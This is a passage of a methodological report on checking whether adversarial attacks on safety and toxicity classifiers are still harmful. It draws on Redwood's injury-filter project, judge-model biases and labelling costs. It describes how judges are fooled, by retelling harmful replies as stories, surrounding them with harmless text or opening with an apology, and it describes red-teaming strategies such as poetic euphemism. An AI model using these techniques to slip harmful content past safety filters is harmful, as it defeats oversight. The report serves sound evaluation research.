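Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. It reports 1,437 replies (78%) as harmful and 5,205 (22%) as harmless, but 1,437 is about 22% of the 6,642 total, so either the percentages or the labels must be swapped. The paper also says that the number of replies falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5, which suggests that 1,437 harmful replies is correct. In that case, people confirmed only about one in five of the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. If the percentages are correct, they confirmed nearly four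 in five, and the inflation would be much smaller. The accuracy figures on balanced data don't depend on which is right, but anyone quoting the share of false successes should check it against the latest version of the paper.

### Changes that people see through

Eiras and colleagues tested how changing a reply's presentation, but not its harmfulness, affects a judge. They had a language model rewrite the 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. New human labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. In a separate test, they left each reply intact but placed harmless text before and after it.

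| Judge | Miss rate on original replies | Retold as stories | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies, but it missed every harmful reply when harmless text surrounded it. The HarmBench classifier withstood that change, but its miss rate reached 94% when Eiras and colleagues added a long enough harmless passage at the end. There were only 50 harmful replies, so each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points, and LlamaGuard's small improvement on stories comes from a single reply. The larger increases are too big to be due to chance.

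Nobody ran a search to find these weaknesses, and the storytelling style wasn't meant to deceive the judge. Nearly all the text in the injury project is in that style, so a researcher who checked a judge on plain chatbot replies and then used it on GPT-3's paraphrases of fan fiction could have missed many real injuries without any sign of a problem.

General-purpose models have similar weaknesses. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models from 2023 and 2024 as judges, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Each judge had to choose the safer of two replies or call it a tie. In one test, the replies were identical except that one opened with an apology, so the correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the reply with the apology. In a more realistic test, the replies came from two different chatbots, and adding an apology to all of one chatbot's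 replies changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

Neither larger models nor the models that agreed best with people were consistently harder to mislead. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that agreement can be a poor guide because, if most safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can score well by looking for apologies. That judge will fail on unsafe replies that contain an apology and safe replies that don't. Panels of judges were more reliable than single judges, but the best panels were still sensitive to features such as apologies.

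How often a judge model agrees with people on ordinary text is weak evidence of how often it agrees with them on attacked text. To measure that, people have to label some of the attacked text.

### Cleaning up attacks on toxicity filters

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, tested this for attacks on toxicity classifiers, which are much closer to this report's problem than jailbreaks are. They ran 25 versions of existing attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, on toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and on offensive tweets. Some of the attacks swapped words and others changed individual letters. They produced 936,742 texts that fooled one of three classifiers.

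Many of these were duplicates, and some were no longer toxic. In one text, a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle had become praise for the "capable geeks" in charge. The researchers removed the duplicates and then used models to filter the rest. To see how well this worked, they drew 200 texts at each stage and had three annotators judge whether each was toxic. A fourth settled any disagreement.

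| Stage | Texts remaining | Toxic, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 936,742 | 88.5% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% |
| Poor grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.7% |
| Unnatural text removed | 401,782 | 88.0% |
| Texts judged harmless removed | 264,672 | 94.2% |

Even before any filtering, nearly nine in ten texts were still toxic. Herel and colleagues found a much lower figure, 27%, for attacks on offensive tweets, but their annotators judged meaning, not toxicity. Zhu and colleagues also included attacks that only misspell words, which readers can easily decipher, and defined toxicity broadly enough to cover a non-explicit request for advice about sex.

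Only the last filtering stage used toxicity judges. One was Mistral-7B, a small language model that was given five worked examples before each text. The other was a version of RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, which the researchers had trained on human labels of similar attacks. A text was kept only if both models classified it as toxic.

The toxic share rose by about six percentage points at this stage. With 200 texts in each sample, the margin of error on that rise is five or six points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain. If the sample percentages are accurate, the filter removed about 33,000 harmless texts and about 104,000 toxic ones, which means that about three quarters of the texts it removed were ones the researchers wanted to keep.

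Part of the reason may be that the judge and the annotators used different definitions of toxicity. The annotators' definition included threats, sexual material and propaganda, while the question in Mistral's prompt was whether the passage contained "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". Because both models had to label a text toxic for it to be kept, either one could also wrongly reject a toxic text. The toxic texts most likely to be rejected were those that fooled the judges as well as the original classifier.

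This would have been hard to predict from the two judges' reported scores. Mistral's accuracy was 76%, and the trained model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of toxic texts caught, was 94%. But in a sample where 88.5% of the texts are toxic, a program that calls everything toxic has an accuracy of 88.5% and an F1 score of 94%. The trained model's AUROC of 0.82 was better than that program's. If the share of toxic texts in the test set was about the same as in the whole collection, the model's AUROC is more informative than its F1 score.

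Harmless texts left after filtering affect the results most for strong classifiers. Zhu and colleagues report that NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, missed 8.9% of the filtered texts based on Wikipedia comments. If about 6% of those texts are harmless, up to two-thirds of the apparent misses could be correct decisions. The same labelling errors have little effect on the result for Llama Guard, which missed 77%.

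Filtering the training data made little difference. The researchers trained two classifiers on either filtered or unfiltered attacks, using the same number of each. One missed 14.6% of the test attacks after training on filtered attacks and 16.6% after training on unfiltered ones. The other missed 23.3% and 22.9%, respectively. The test attacks had passed through the same filter, so this comparison can't show how the classifiers would do on the toxic texts that the filter discarded.

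A judge's results depend on what it is given, as a newer system, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), shows. GPT-4o made edits meant to remove a superficial clue from a text, such as the word "never", without changing the correct label. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then checked whether the label still held. To choose this judge, Ravuru and Srivastava tested six models on 1,350 sentence pairs from an existing dataset of cases on which people disagreed. Five models were right 79.5% to 81.6% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B was right 66.7%.

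The edits that Qwen accepted were better than you would expect from these scores. A graduate-level reviewer read 100 of them and found that 94 had kept their label, including 49 of the 50 that came from online comments labelled for toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the gap to the test pairs, which were unusually ambiguous. The quality of the edits made by GPT-4o also explains part of it. On the ambiguous pairs, Qwen accepted 72.7% of correct labels and rejected 84.1% of wrong ones. Even with that many errors, 94% of the accepted edits would be correct if GPT-4o had kept the label in 77% of its attempts.

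GPT-4o's rewrites were meant to keep the original label, and it received the judge's feedback to help it do so. An attack on a good classifier produces a very different mix of harmful and harmless texts. The hypothetical classifier with a 2% miss rate passed 18 harmful rewrites and 90 harmless ones. With the same error rates, Qwen would confirm about 13 of the harmful texts and 14 of the harmless ones as harmful, so fewer than half of its confirmations would be correct.

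## How far can the human labels be trusted?

Human labels contain errors, though researchers usually count a disagreement between a judge model and a person as the judge's mistake. People skim, misread their instructions and interpret the same sentence differently. Attacks on a safety classifier produce texts that make all of this more likely.

### How the injury project labelled its texts

Ziegler and colleagues recruited labellers through Surge AI, the freelancing site Upwork and a Facebook post, and Redwood staff also labelled some texts. More than 100 people took part, but 25 supplied over 95% of the labels. The project's datasets needed at least 490,000 labels, so those 25 people averaged more than 18,000 each. The filter learned what counts as an injury mainly from them, and if two or three of them shared a bad habit, it could have affected tens of thousands of labels.

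New labellers had to match the staff's labels on ten snippets, and Redwood audited some of each labeller's later work. A test like this catches people who have misunderstood the task, but it is too short to measure their accuracy. Someone who gets 90% of items right still has a 35% chance of matching all ten. Researchers may also choose easy test items. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 experiment on labelling quotations, took its four test questions from items on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. Weak vetting can force researchers to discard much of their data. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, a 2026 study of how people interpret the word "they", had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers.

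The injury project's labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". To reduce bias, the researchers didn't tell them where a snippet came from. A labeller who knew a text came from an attack might look harder for an injury, or assume there was one.

The writer of an attack can also misjudge whether it describes an injury, because they know which injury they had in mind. Contractors believed their handwritten attacks described injuries, but labellers called only 46% of those in the training set injurious. They called 62% of tool-assisted rewrites injurious. Labellers may have marked some of the rest "Unsure", but the gap is still large enough that someone other than the writer has to check.

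In the training set, 89% of snippets got only one label. When a snippet had conflicting labels, a staff member's label was used if there was one, and otherwise the most common label. Ties went to the more injurious label. In the test sets, two people labelled every snippet, and a more trusted auditor decided whenever they disagreed.

### More disagreement on attacked text

The two labellers disagreed on 391 of about 100,000 ordinary test snippets, or 0.39%. They disagreed on 351 of the adversarial texts, or 10.2%, which is 26 times the rate for ordinary snippets.

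Some of this difference comes from the mix of texts. Nearly 98% of the ordinary snippets contained no injury, and people rarely disagree about clearly harmless text. Cohen's kappa gives a fairer comparison because it corrects for chance agreement. Based on the published figures, kappa is about 0.92 for the ordinary snippets and about 0.62 for the adversarial texts, if 84% of the adversarial texts contained an injury, as in the final set of tool-assisted rewrites. The adversarial texts were therefore harder to label even after allowing for the mix.

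Wang and colleagues found a similar drop with film reviews. To qualify, their Mechanical Turk workers had to label at least 85% of 20 practice items correctly, with the correct answer shown after each. Those who qualified had a kappa of 0.74 on ordinary reviews, but it averaged 0.26 on attacked ones. Kappa also differed by attack. It was 0.50 for one that introduces typing errors and 0.20 for TextFooler, which substitutes words.

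Disagreement rates also give a rough idea of how often a single label is wrong. If each labeller errs with probability *e*, independently of the other, two labellers disagree with probability

*2e(1 − e)*

For the injury project, this gives an error rate of about 0.2% per label on ordinary text and 5.4% on attacked text. Even a 5.4% error rate can produce many false attacks when harmless candidates far outnumber harmful ones. In the earlier example, a classifier with a 2% miss rate passed 18 harmful rewrites and 90 harmless ones. A person who mislabels 5.4% of each kind would confirm about 17 of the harmful texts and five of the harmless ones, so more than a fifth of the confirmed attacks would be false. With two labels and a tie-break, the error rate falls to about 0.8%, and about 96% of the confirmed attacks would be real.

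That improvement depends on the labellers making their mistakes independently. If an implied injury is easy to overlook, both labellers may miss it, and then no auditor sees the text. Two labellers who misunderstand a rule in the same way will also agree, so the disagreement rate doesn't include the errors they share.

### Why attacks end up at the border

An attacker wants the lowest possible score for a text that is still harmful:

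*minimize s(x′) subject to O(x′) = harmful*

The easiest way to lower the classifier's score is often to weaken the injury until it only just counts, and many of the injury project's contractors did this. The instructions on their screen read "your label for it should still clearly be a Yes", but the tool measured only the score, so contractors had to judge for themselves whether the label was still a clear Yes.

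Two rewrites from the final test are borderline in different ways. In one, John tells Sara that if he manages to wound a man, he will text her something about the weather, in case anyone is reading their messages. A few hours later, she gets a text predicting snow. The injury is well hidden, but a reader who remembers the code will understand that John has wounded the man.

In the other, a woman needs several attempts to slit someone's throat, and her companion Raiden remarks that she struggled. She replies that Raiden made it look easy the day before. The throat-slitting is already in the prompt, so the label depends on whether her reply reveals another killing. It probably does, but an attentive reader could reasonably doubt it.

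Not every successful attack is borderline, as the exploding-heart passage shows, but the contractors mostly submitted indirect injuries, which explains much of the disagreement.

### The missing "Unsure" button

Labellers of the final test sets had no option to mark an example as unsure. A miscommunication with the labelling company had removed the option from the ordinary test set, and Ziegler and colleagues then left it out of the adversarial one for consistency. They report that, as a result, labellers marked many borderline rewrites "Yes".

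Labellers called 84% of these rewrites injurious, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the training set. The missing option probably explains part of the increase, but the contractors also had more practice by then.

Counting doubtful texts as injurious made the classifier cautious in training, but in a test it means the classifier fails whenever it judges a doubtful text safe. Contractors tended to write more borderline texts when they attacked the better-trained classifiers, so those classifiers probably had the most debatable failures counted against them. If so, the finding that training doubled the time needed for a successful attack may understate the improvement.

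The remedy that Ziegler described to Filan, a narrow definition for tests and a wider one for training, would work like this with some invented sentences:

| Text | In training | If the filter passes it in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Marta slipped on the ice and broke her wrist. | Block | Failure |
| Marta slipped on the ice, and she won't be playing the piano this month. | Block | No failure |
| Marta slipped on the ice and broke her watch. | Pass | No failure |

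Labellers can now disagree about whether the piano sentence describes an injury without changing the measured miss rate. Attackers will still push towards the edge of the narrow definition, and people will disagree about some texts there too. But those texts should be harder to get past the filter, because it has learned to block texts on both sides of that edge. It will also raise more false alarms, by blocking sentences that nobody considers catastrophic.

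### What each rule for combining labels discards

Researchers who collect several labels for each text need a rule for combining them. Zhu and colleagues accepted a label if all three annotators agreed and otherwise asked a fourth person to decide. Wang and colleagues collected five labels and kept a text only if at least four people agreed and their answer matched the original label.

Suppose that a share *p* of all suitable readers would call a text harmful. These are the chances that it ends up with the label "harmful" under each rule:

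- Injury project's tests (two labels and a tie-break): *p² + 2p²(1 − p)*
- Zhu and colleagues: *p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*
- Wang and colleagues: *p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)*

The first two expressions both simplify to *3p² − 2p³*, so the extra annotator brings no benefit if the person who settles disagreements is only as accurate as the others. The benefit has to come from choosing someone who knows the policy better to settle them.

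| Readers who would call the text harmful | One label | Injury project's tests, Zhu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 3% |

The stricter rule suits a public test set, where every label should be hard to dispute. It works poorly for estimating a filter's miss rate, because it leaves out nearly half of the texts that 70% of readers would call harmful. These texts are often subtle, and a filter is likely to miss them.

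Of the texts that workers checked, Wang and colleagues removed more because the workers disagreed with each other than because the label had clearly changed. The workers weren't always unanimous on the remaining texts either. A randomly chosen worker matched the majority on 87% of the remaining film reviews, so about two-thirds of those reviews must have had one dissenter.

Zhu and colleagues removed difficult cases, those labelled "unsure", from the data they used to train and test one of their toxicity judges. They then used the judge to filter a collection that presumably still contained such cases, but its reported scores don't show how it handled them.

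### Whose judgment counts?

Attentive people can understand a text in the same way and still disagree about whether it is toxic, so careless reading and ambiguous sentences don't explain all the disagreement over toxicity labels.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared toxicity ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Each post was rated by three members of the group it was about and three people outside it. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, particularly posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw.

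Group membership doesn't account for all of the 27.5%. A panel of three is small, and agreement among the annotators was low, between 0.30 and 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. If 70% of all readers would call a post toxic, two panels of three drawn at random from those readers would reach different majority verdicts about a third of the time. But Suvarna and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the two sides' ratings, and chance doesn't explain why the direction of the difference changes from group to group.

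The confirmation rate of an attack on a toxicity filter can depend on who checks the results. Hiring more labellers of the same kind makes the rate more stable but doesn't settle whose view it should represent. Suvarna and colleagues used the verdicts of the targeted group as the correct labels. There are good reasons for that choice, but it is a policy decision, and a company could reasonably choose otherwise.

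Even people in the same group may disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies reclaimed language, such as slurs that members of the insulted group use among themselves, and argues that comparing insiders with outsiders misses differences among the insiders. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) criticizes majority votes for erasing minority viewpoints, and instead models how different groups of annotators perceive the same text.

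Injury is much easier to label than hate speech, since people of different backgrounds should mostly agree that a broken wrist is an injury. So the injury project's disagreement rates are probably a poor guide to how often labelers will disagree when researchers attack a hate speech filter.

### Labellers who ask a model

A researcher may pay for human labels and get a model's answers without knowing it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of the Mechanical Turk workers in its study used a language model to summarize texts. A later paper, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to use them, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by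 about half.

Crowdworkers' use of language models remains a problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true share affected may be higher, since the most experienced researchers reported it more often and many cases probably go unnoticed. Nine respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

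All these figures concern written answers, and Velutharambath and colleagues say that little is known about how model use varies between tasks. Clicking "Yes" or "No" takes so little effort that a worker may not bother to consult a model. But if a worker does consult one, a click has no writing style that could reveal it.

If labellers do consult models, having two people label each text may not help. Two people who paste a text into the same model will usually get the same answer, so they will disagree less often and their labels will look more reliable, even where the model is wrong. A researcher who hired people because no model could be trusted to check the classifier would then be relying on a model.

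Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to detect this from the labels alone. The researcher gets a model's labels for some of the same items and measures how much two workers agree beyond what those labels can explain. If both workers copied the model, little agreement remains. Two careful readers will still agree on some items that the model got wrong. For example, they might both answer "Yes" on a hidden injury, such as John's text message, where a model answers "No". Zhang and colleagues found that their method detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourced datasets.

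Models can influence human labels even when nobody cheats. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) showed some of its 410 annotators a model's suggested labels, and their answers moved towards the suggestions. The model then scored better against those answers. Anyone using human labels to test a judge should therefore hide the judge's verdicts until the annotators have answered.

### Harms that need an expert

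Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries partly because a large team without special training could recognize them. Many safety policies also cover harms that such a team can't assess, such as instructions for making chemical or biological weapons.

A lay reader can see that a text claims to give dangerous instructions but can't tell whether they would work. A rewriting program could replace one technical term with another and make the instructions useless, and only a specialist would notice, because the text would look just as dangerous. A lay reader could also make the opposite mistake and label a text harmless because the rewrite expresses the dangerous content in terms they don't recognize.

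How far lay readers' labels can be trusted depends on the policy. If it forbids any text that appears to offer harmful instructions, lay readers can apply it reasonably well. If it forbids only text that would give someone real help, the researcher needs experts, and adding more lay labellers won't replace them.

The material can also distress the people who read it. Zhu and colleagues warned their in-house annotators about racist and sexual content, obtained their written consent and had an ethics board approve the work. Most of the texts in the injury project were harmless fiction, but people who check attacks on a filter for threats or abuse may spend most of their time reading real threats or abuse.

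### When is a label the truth?

Marta doesn't exist, so no medical record can show whether she was hurt. The injury project's definition relies on "the most natural interpretation of the text", which depends on how people read it. If nearly all careful readers who know the rules find an injury in a sentence, no further fact could prove them wrong, so in this sense human judgment is the ground truth by definition.

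That definition refers to careful readers in general, but a single label records one person's answer on one occasion. With John's text message, the labeler may have forgotten the code. More labels will usually correct that mistake, because most attentive readers will reach the same answer.

More labels can't settle the exchange with Raiden in the same way. If half of careful readers see a second killing in it and half don't, a hundred labels will measure the split accurately, but the exchange will still have no single correct label until someone makes the definition more precise. Zhu and colleagues told their annotators to follow the written definition even where it was broader or narrower than their own idea of toxicity, but this resolves only the cases the definition covers.

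If the policy requires labelers to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, the right answer depends on chemistry or biology, and lay readers could all agree on the wrong one.

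## How does the price of labels decide which attacks are used?

More labels per text, better vetting and expert labellers all cost money, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose attacks that it can afford to check. It pays to produce each candidate and to have someone label it, and it pays just as much for the candidates that turn out to be harmless. The cost of one confirmed adversarial example is therefore

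*(g + l) / c*

where *g* is the cost of producing a candidate, *l* is the cost of labelling it, and *c* is the confirmation rate, the share of candidates that people find to be still harmful. If a candidate costs $4 to write and $1 to label, and half of the candidates are harmful, each confirmed example costs $10.

Attempts that the classifier blocks never reach a labeller, so they only add to *g*. A program can discard thousands of them at almost no cost, while a person may spend 20 minutes on versions that the classifier keeps blocking.

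Ordinary texts that the classifier passes are the cheapest candidates to produce, but hardly any of them are harmful. In the injury project's test on 100,033 ordinary snippets, the first classifier passed about 72,700, and two of those were injurious. Finding each mistake this way would take about 36,000 labels, or $18,000 at 50 cents a label. Ziegler told Filan that collecting the labels for that test was "actually kind of expensive". An attack is worth using if it raises the share of candidates confirmed as harmful by a larger factor than it raises the cost of each candidate.

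### What the injury project got for its labels

Ziegler and colleagues report how many texts each attack added to the training set and the share that people labelled injurious. Dividing 1 by that share gives the number of texts people had to label for each injurious one.

| Attack | Texts | Injurious | Texts labelled per injurious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 2.2 |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 4.8 |
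| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% | 1.6 |

The shares were similar (47%, 23% and 67%) in the separate data the team used to tune its classifiers, so the ranking does not depend on a single sample.

The figure for paraphrases probably understates how often GPT-3 kept the injury when it paraphrased an injurious text. According to the paper, the team paraphrased the handwritten attacks, and people found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten attacks. If the team paraphrased all of them, and the harmless ones never produced an injurious paraphrase, then about 46% of the paraphrases of injurious texts still contained an injury (0.21 divided by 0.46). But Ziegler told Filan that some of the originals were "just some injurious example", which suggests that more than 46% of the originals contained an injury. The true figure is therefore between 21% and 46%. A team that labelled its originals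 first and paraphrased only the injurious ones would need to label between 2.2 and 4.8 paraphrases for each injurious one it found.

The figure for tool-assisted rewrites is also uncertain. In a follow-up, the team said people had labelled 79% of the rewrites in the training set as injurious, compared with 62% in the paper. Neither the paper nor the follow-up explains the difference, but it may come from the "Unsure" labels, which the researchers counted as injurious when they trained the classifier. If so, labellers were unsure about 17% of the rewrites, or roughly 830 texts. Counting "Unsure" as injurious would probably raise the shares for the other two attacks as well.

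Labels are only part of the cost of an attack. In a smaller experiment, the researchers timed contractors attacking the first and last classifiers, with and without the rewriting tool. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Minutes per successful attack | First classifier | Last classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

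The tool cut the time by about a third against the first classifier and by about two-fifths against the last. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without it.

### Which attack is cheapest?

The project's researchers hired labellers through another company and didn't know their hourly pay, so the prices here are invented. Suppose labellers earn $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute, and each label takes one minute. Suppose also that GPT-3's paraphrases cost almost nothing to produce and that the confirmation rates match those in the training set.

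Against the first classifier, writing an attack by hand costs $10 and labeling it costs 50 cents. Since 46% of these attacks are injurious, each confirmed one costs $10.50 / 0.46, or about $23. The tool reduces this to $11, and a confirmed paraphrase costs $2.40. Against the last classifier, a confirmed attack costs $49 by hand and $22 with the tool.

These figures are based on the assumption that the published minutes are the time per submitted attack. If the researchers counted only attacks that labellers confirmed, both human methods are cheaper than shown here, but their order stays the same.

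The price of a paraphrase leaves out the cost of writing the original. The project had about eight paraphrases for every handwritten attack. Dividing the total cost of writing and labelling both kinds by the number of injurious texts they produced gives $6.60 per injurious text. That is still the lowest cost of the three methods, although eight versions of one idea are worth less than eight separate ideas.

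Paraphrasing needs the most labels, so expensive labels raise its cost the most. Against the first classifier, it is cheaper than the rewriting tool only if a label costs less than about half as much as writing a candidate. Labels could cost more than that if the policy requires specialists to check the texts but lets ordinary contractors write them.

It also suffers when the classifier improves, because a growing share of the paraphrases that pass are harmless. This table starts from the project's 21% and shows what happens as the classifier's miss rate on injurious paraphrases falls:

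| Miss rate on injurious paraphrases | Confirmation rate | Cost per confirmed paraphrase, label at $0.50 | Cost per confirmed paraphrase, label at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the project | 21% | $2.40 | $14 |
| Half of that | 12% | $4.30 | $26 |
| A tenth | 2.6% | $19 | $116 |
| A hundredth | 0.27% | $189 | $1,132 |

A tool-assisted rewrite that beats the last classifier costs $22 when labels cost 50 cents each and $26 when they cost $3. Paraphrasing is the better choice until the miss rate falls to about a tenth of its starting value with 50-cent labels, or to half with $3 labels.

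Human attackers also need more time as the classifier improves, but they discard most harmless texts as they work, so they don't send labellers a growing number of them. The calculation assumes that the attackers' confirmation rate stays at 62% against a strong classifier, which may be optimistic. A team with a weak classifier and cheap labels is better off having a model write the candidates and paying people to read them, but if the classifier is strong or labels are expensive, people's time is better spent on writing.

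Helping the writer can also raise the success rate. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) used a similar measure of cost for a different task. They paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, with a bonus for each valid question that a question-answering model got wrong. Other workers checked whether the questions were valid.

| Help for the writer | Median time per question | Valid questions that fooled the model | Time per success |
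|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 seconds | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
| Suggested questions | 64 seconds | 6.3% | 21 minutes |
| Suggested questions and answers | 44 seconds | 9.5% | 11 minutes |

Giving people suggested questions more than tripled the share of their questions that fooled the question-answering model, though it did not make them write any faster. The suggestions came from a model trained on questions that people had previously written to fool other models, and the researchers showed writers the ones that the question-answering model handled worst. Many of these were poor questions, but the writers could fix them. A program that selects questions without checking their quality can therefore still save money if a person edits its output.

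### How many judgements each attack needs

The cost model assumes that a person labels each candidate once, when it is finished. Some attacks need judgements much earlier.

| Kind of attack | When someone has to judge the text | Judgements per finished text |
|---|---|---|
| Search guided by both the score and the label | At every step | Hundreds or more |
| Paraphrasing by a language model | When the text is finished | One |
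| Writing or rewriting by a person | While working, and again at the end | One by a second person |
| Small edits that researchers assume are harmless to the label | Never, or only for a sample | None or very few |

The first row includes several well-known methods. A gradient search calculates how changing each word would affect the classifier's score and makes the changes that lower it most. An evolutionary search makes many altered copies of a text, keeps the best ones and alters those again. In reinforcement learning, a model writes texts, is rewarded for the good ones and gradually learns to write more like them.

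For all three, a text succeeds if it gets a low score and is still harmful. Having a person confirm the harm at every step would make the search too slow and expensive to be practical.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 crowdworkers attack a classifier of film reviews by replacing individual words, and ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews. They counted how many times each attacker queried the classifier per successful attack. Separately, they paid people £1.50 to rate 30 texts, or 5p per rating. The last column shows what it would cost to have a person judge the text at every query.

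| Attacker | Queries per success | Cost of judging every query at 5p |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.9 | 55p |
| BAE | 293 | £15 |
| TextFooler | 515 | £26 |
| GeneticAttack, an evolutionary search | 3,558 | £178 |
| SememePSO, a search with a swarm of candidates | 140,956 | £7,048 |

Some queries wouldn't need a judgement, since TextFooler, for example, uses some only to find out which words matter. But judging even a tenth of SememePSO's queries would cost more than £700 for one altered film review. Reinforcement learning has another problem, which is that the model changes as it learns, so labels for its early attempts can't be used to tell whether its later ones are harmful.

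Researchers who use these methods therefore run the search without people. They either replace the label with a similarity score or a judge model during the search, or ignore it until the end. The injury team tried such a substitute when it rewarded a language model for making two classifiers disagree.

Checking only at the end worked well for Mozes and colleagues. When people rated the finished reviews, 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks had kept their original sentiment, compared with 58% of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers had been told to preserve the meaning, so they misjudged their own work. People need few queries, but their attacks are not cheap. Each worker received $12.40, which also covered some practice tasks, and only about half of their attempts fooled the classifier. Each attack that fooled it and kept its sentiment therefore cost about $11, before paying anyone to check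 it.

### Checking during the search or after it

The injury project's rewriting tool is a compromise between an automatic search and free writing. During the search, the person rejects suggestions that would remove the injury, and so can stop a mistake before the program builds on it.

Whether it is worth having a person check every change depends on how likely each change is to keep the harm. Suppose a rewrite needs ten changes, each with the same chance *r* of keeping the harm, and one bad change makes the text harmless. If people check only finished rewrites, they have to check *1/r¹⁰* of them on average to find one that is still harmful. If they check every change and undo the bad ones, they need *10/r* checks on average to finish one harmful rewrite.

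| Chance that a change keeps the harm | Checks needed, looking only at the end | Checks needed, looking at every change |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 11 |
| 80% | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| 70% | 35 | 14 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 20 |

Checking at the end is far cheaper if most changes are safe. The two methods cost the same when about 77% of changes are safe, and below that, checking at the end quickly becomes impractical. Film reviews are probably near the top of the table, and injury texts whose labels depend on one or two words are probably further down. Checking during the search also has the advantage that reading a single changed word is quicker than reading a whole text.

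Paraphrasing avoids this problem because the model rewrites the whole text at once, leaving no intermediate versions to judge. One check at the end is enough, and checking is much quicker than writing. Surge AI's article about its work on attacks, *How would a language model save Princess Peach?*, says that "generation is much harder than recognition" and that the writer often needed hours to find a single adversarial example.

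### Small edits

Researchers can avoid most of the labelling by making only changes they expect to preserve the label, such as replacing a word with a synonym. That expectation often fails, for reasons explained in earlier sections. Even when it holds, the attacks may be too weak to reveal much.

Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, compared small edits with larger rewrites. They started with toxic comments from an online forum and attacked the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a free service that scores comments. In each of five tests, they left one type of toxicity, such as threats, out of the starting comments.

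Their text says that replacing words with synonyms from WordNet fooled the classifier less than 10% of the time, but their results range from 6% to 20% across the five tests. In the test that left out attacks on people's identity, all three methods of making small edits did badly:

| Method | Texts that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|
| Random insertions, deletions and swaps | 2% |
| WordNet synonyms | 6% |
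| CLARE, which uses a language model to fill in words | 8% |
| Polyjuice, which uses GPT-2 to rewrite the text | 44% |
| Rewriting by PaLM 2, a larger language model | 48% |
| The same, after explaining why the comment is toxic | 57% |

The success rates rest on the assumption that each altered comment was still toxic. That assumption is much less safe for the rewrites than for the synonyms. Polyjuice can negate a sentence or delete part of it, and either change could remove an insult. In one example from the paper, a language model replaced the swear word in an angry comment about Maryland with "insane", and many readers would no longer call the result toxic.

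The larger rewrites would probably still succeed more often than synonym swaps after a human check. Even if every synonym swap kept its toxicity, people would have to reject about seven in eight of PaLM 2's successes to erase its lead. The size of that lead is much less certain, because it depends on labels that the comparison doesn't include.

When few attacks get past the classifier, people have few results to label, since the blocked attacks don't need checking. But the test is also less informative, because a classifier that catches nearly every synonym swap may still miss the X-ray sentence about Marta's wrist, which no series of synonym swaps would produce.

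### What the cheapest examples leave out

Cost per confirmed example counts every example equally, so trying to keep it low encourages attackers to repeat whatever already works. Surge AI warns that paying a bonus for each example "incentivizes reusing simple, existing strategies" instead of inventing new ones. In its account of the injury project, Surge AI says that once its team found a trick that worked, they could "double down" on it and explore variations. One such trick was to describe bleeding in poetic language that the classifier didn't associate with violence.

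Retraining the classifier on the new examples makes old tricks fail, so attackers have to look for others, but it also makes each new example more expensive. Contractors using the rewriting tool took twice as long per attack against the last classifier as against the first, so the same budget bought half as many examples. A team that only wanted as many examples as possible would never retrain its classifier during the attack.

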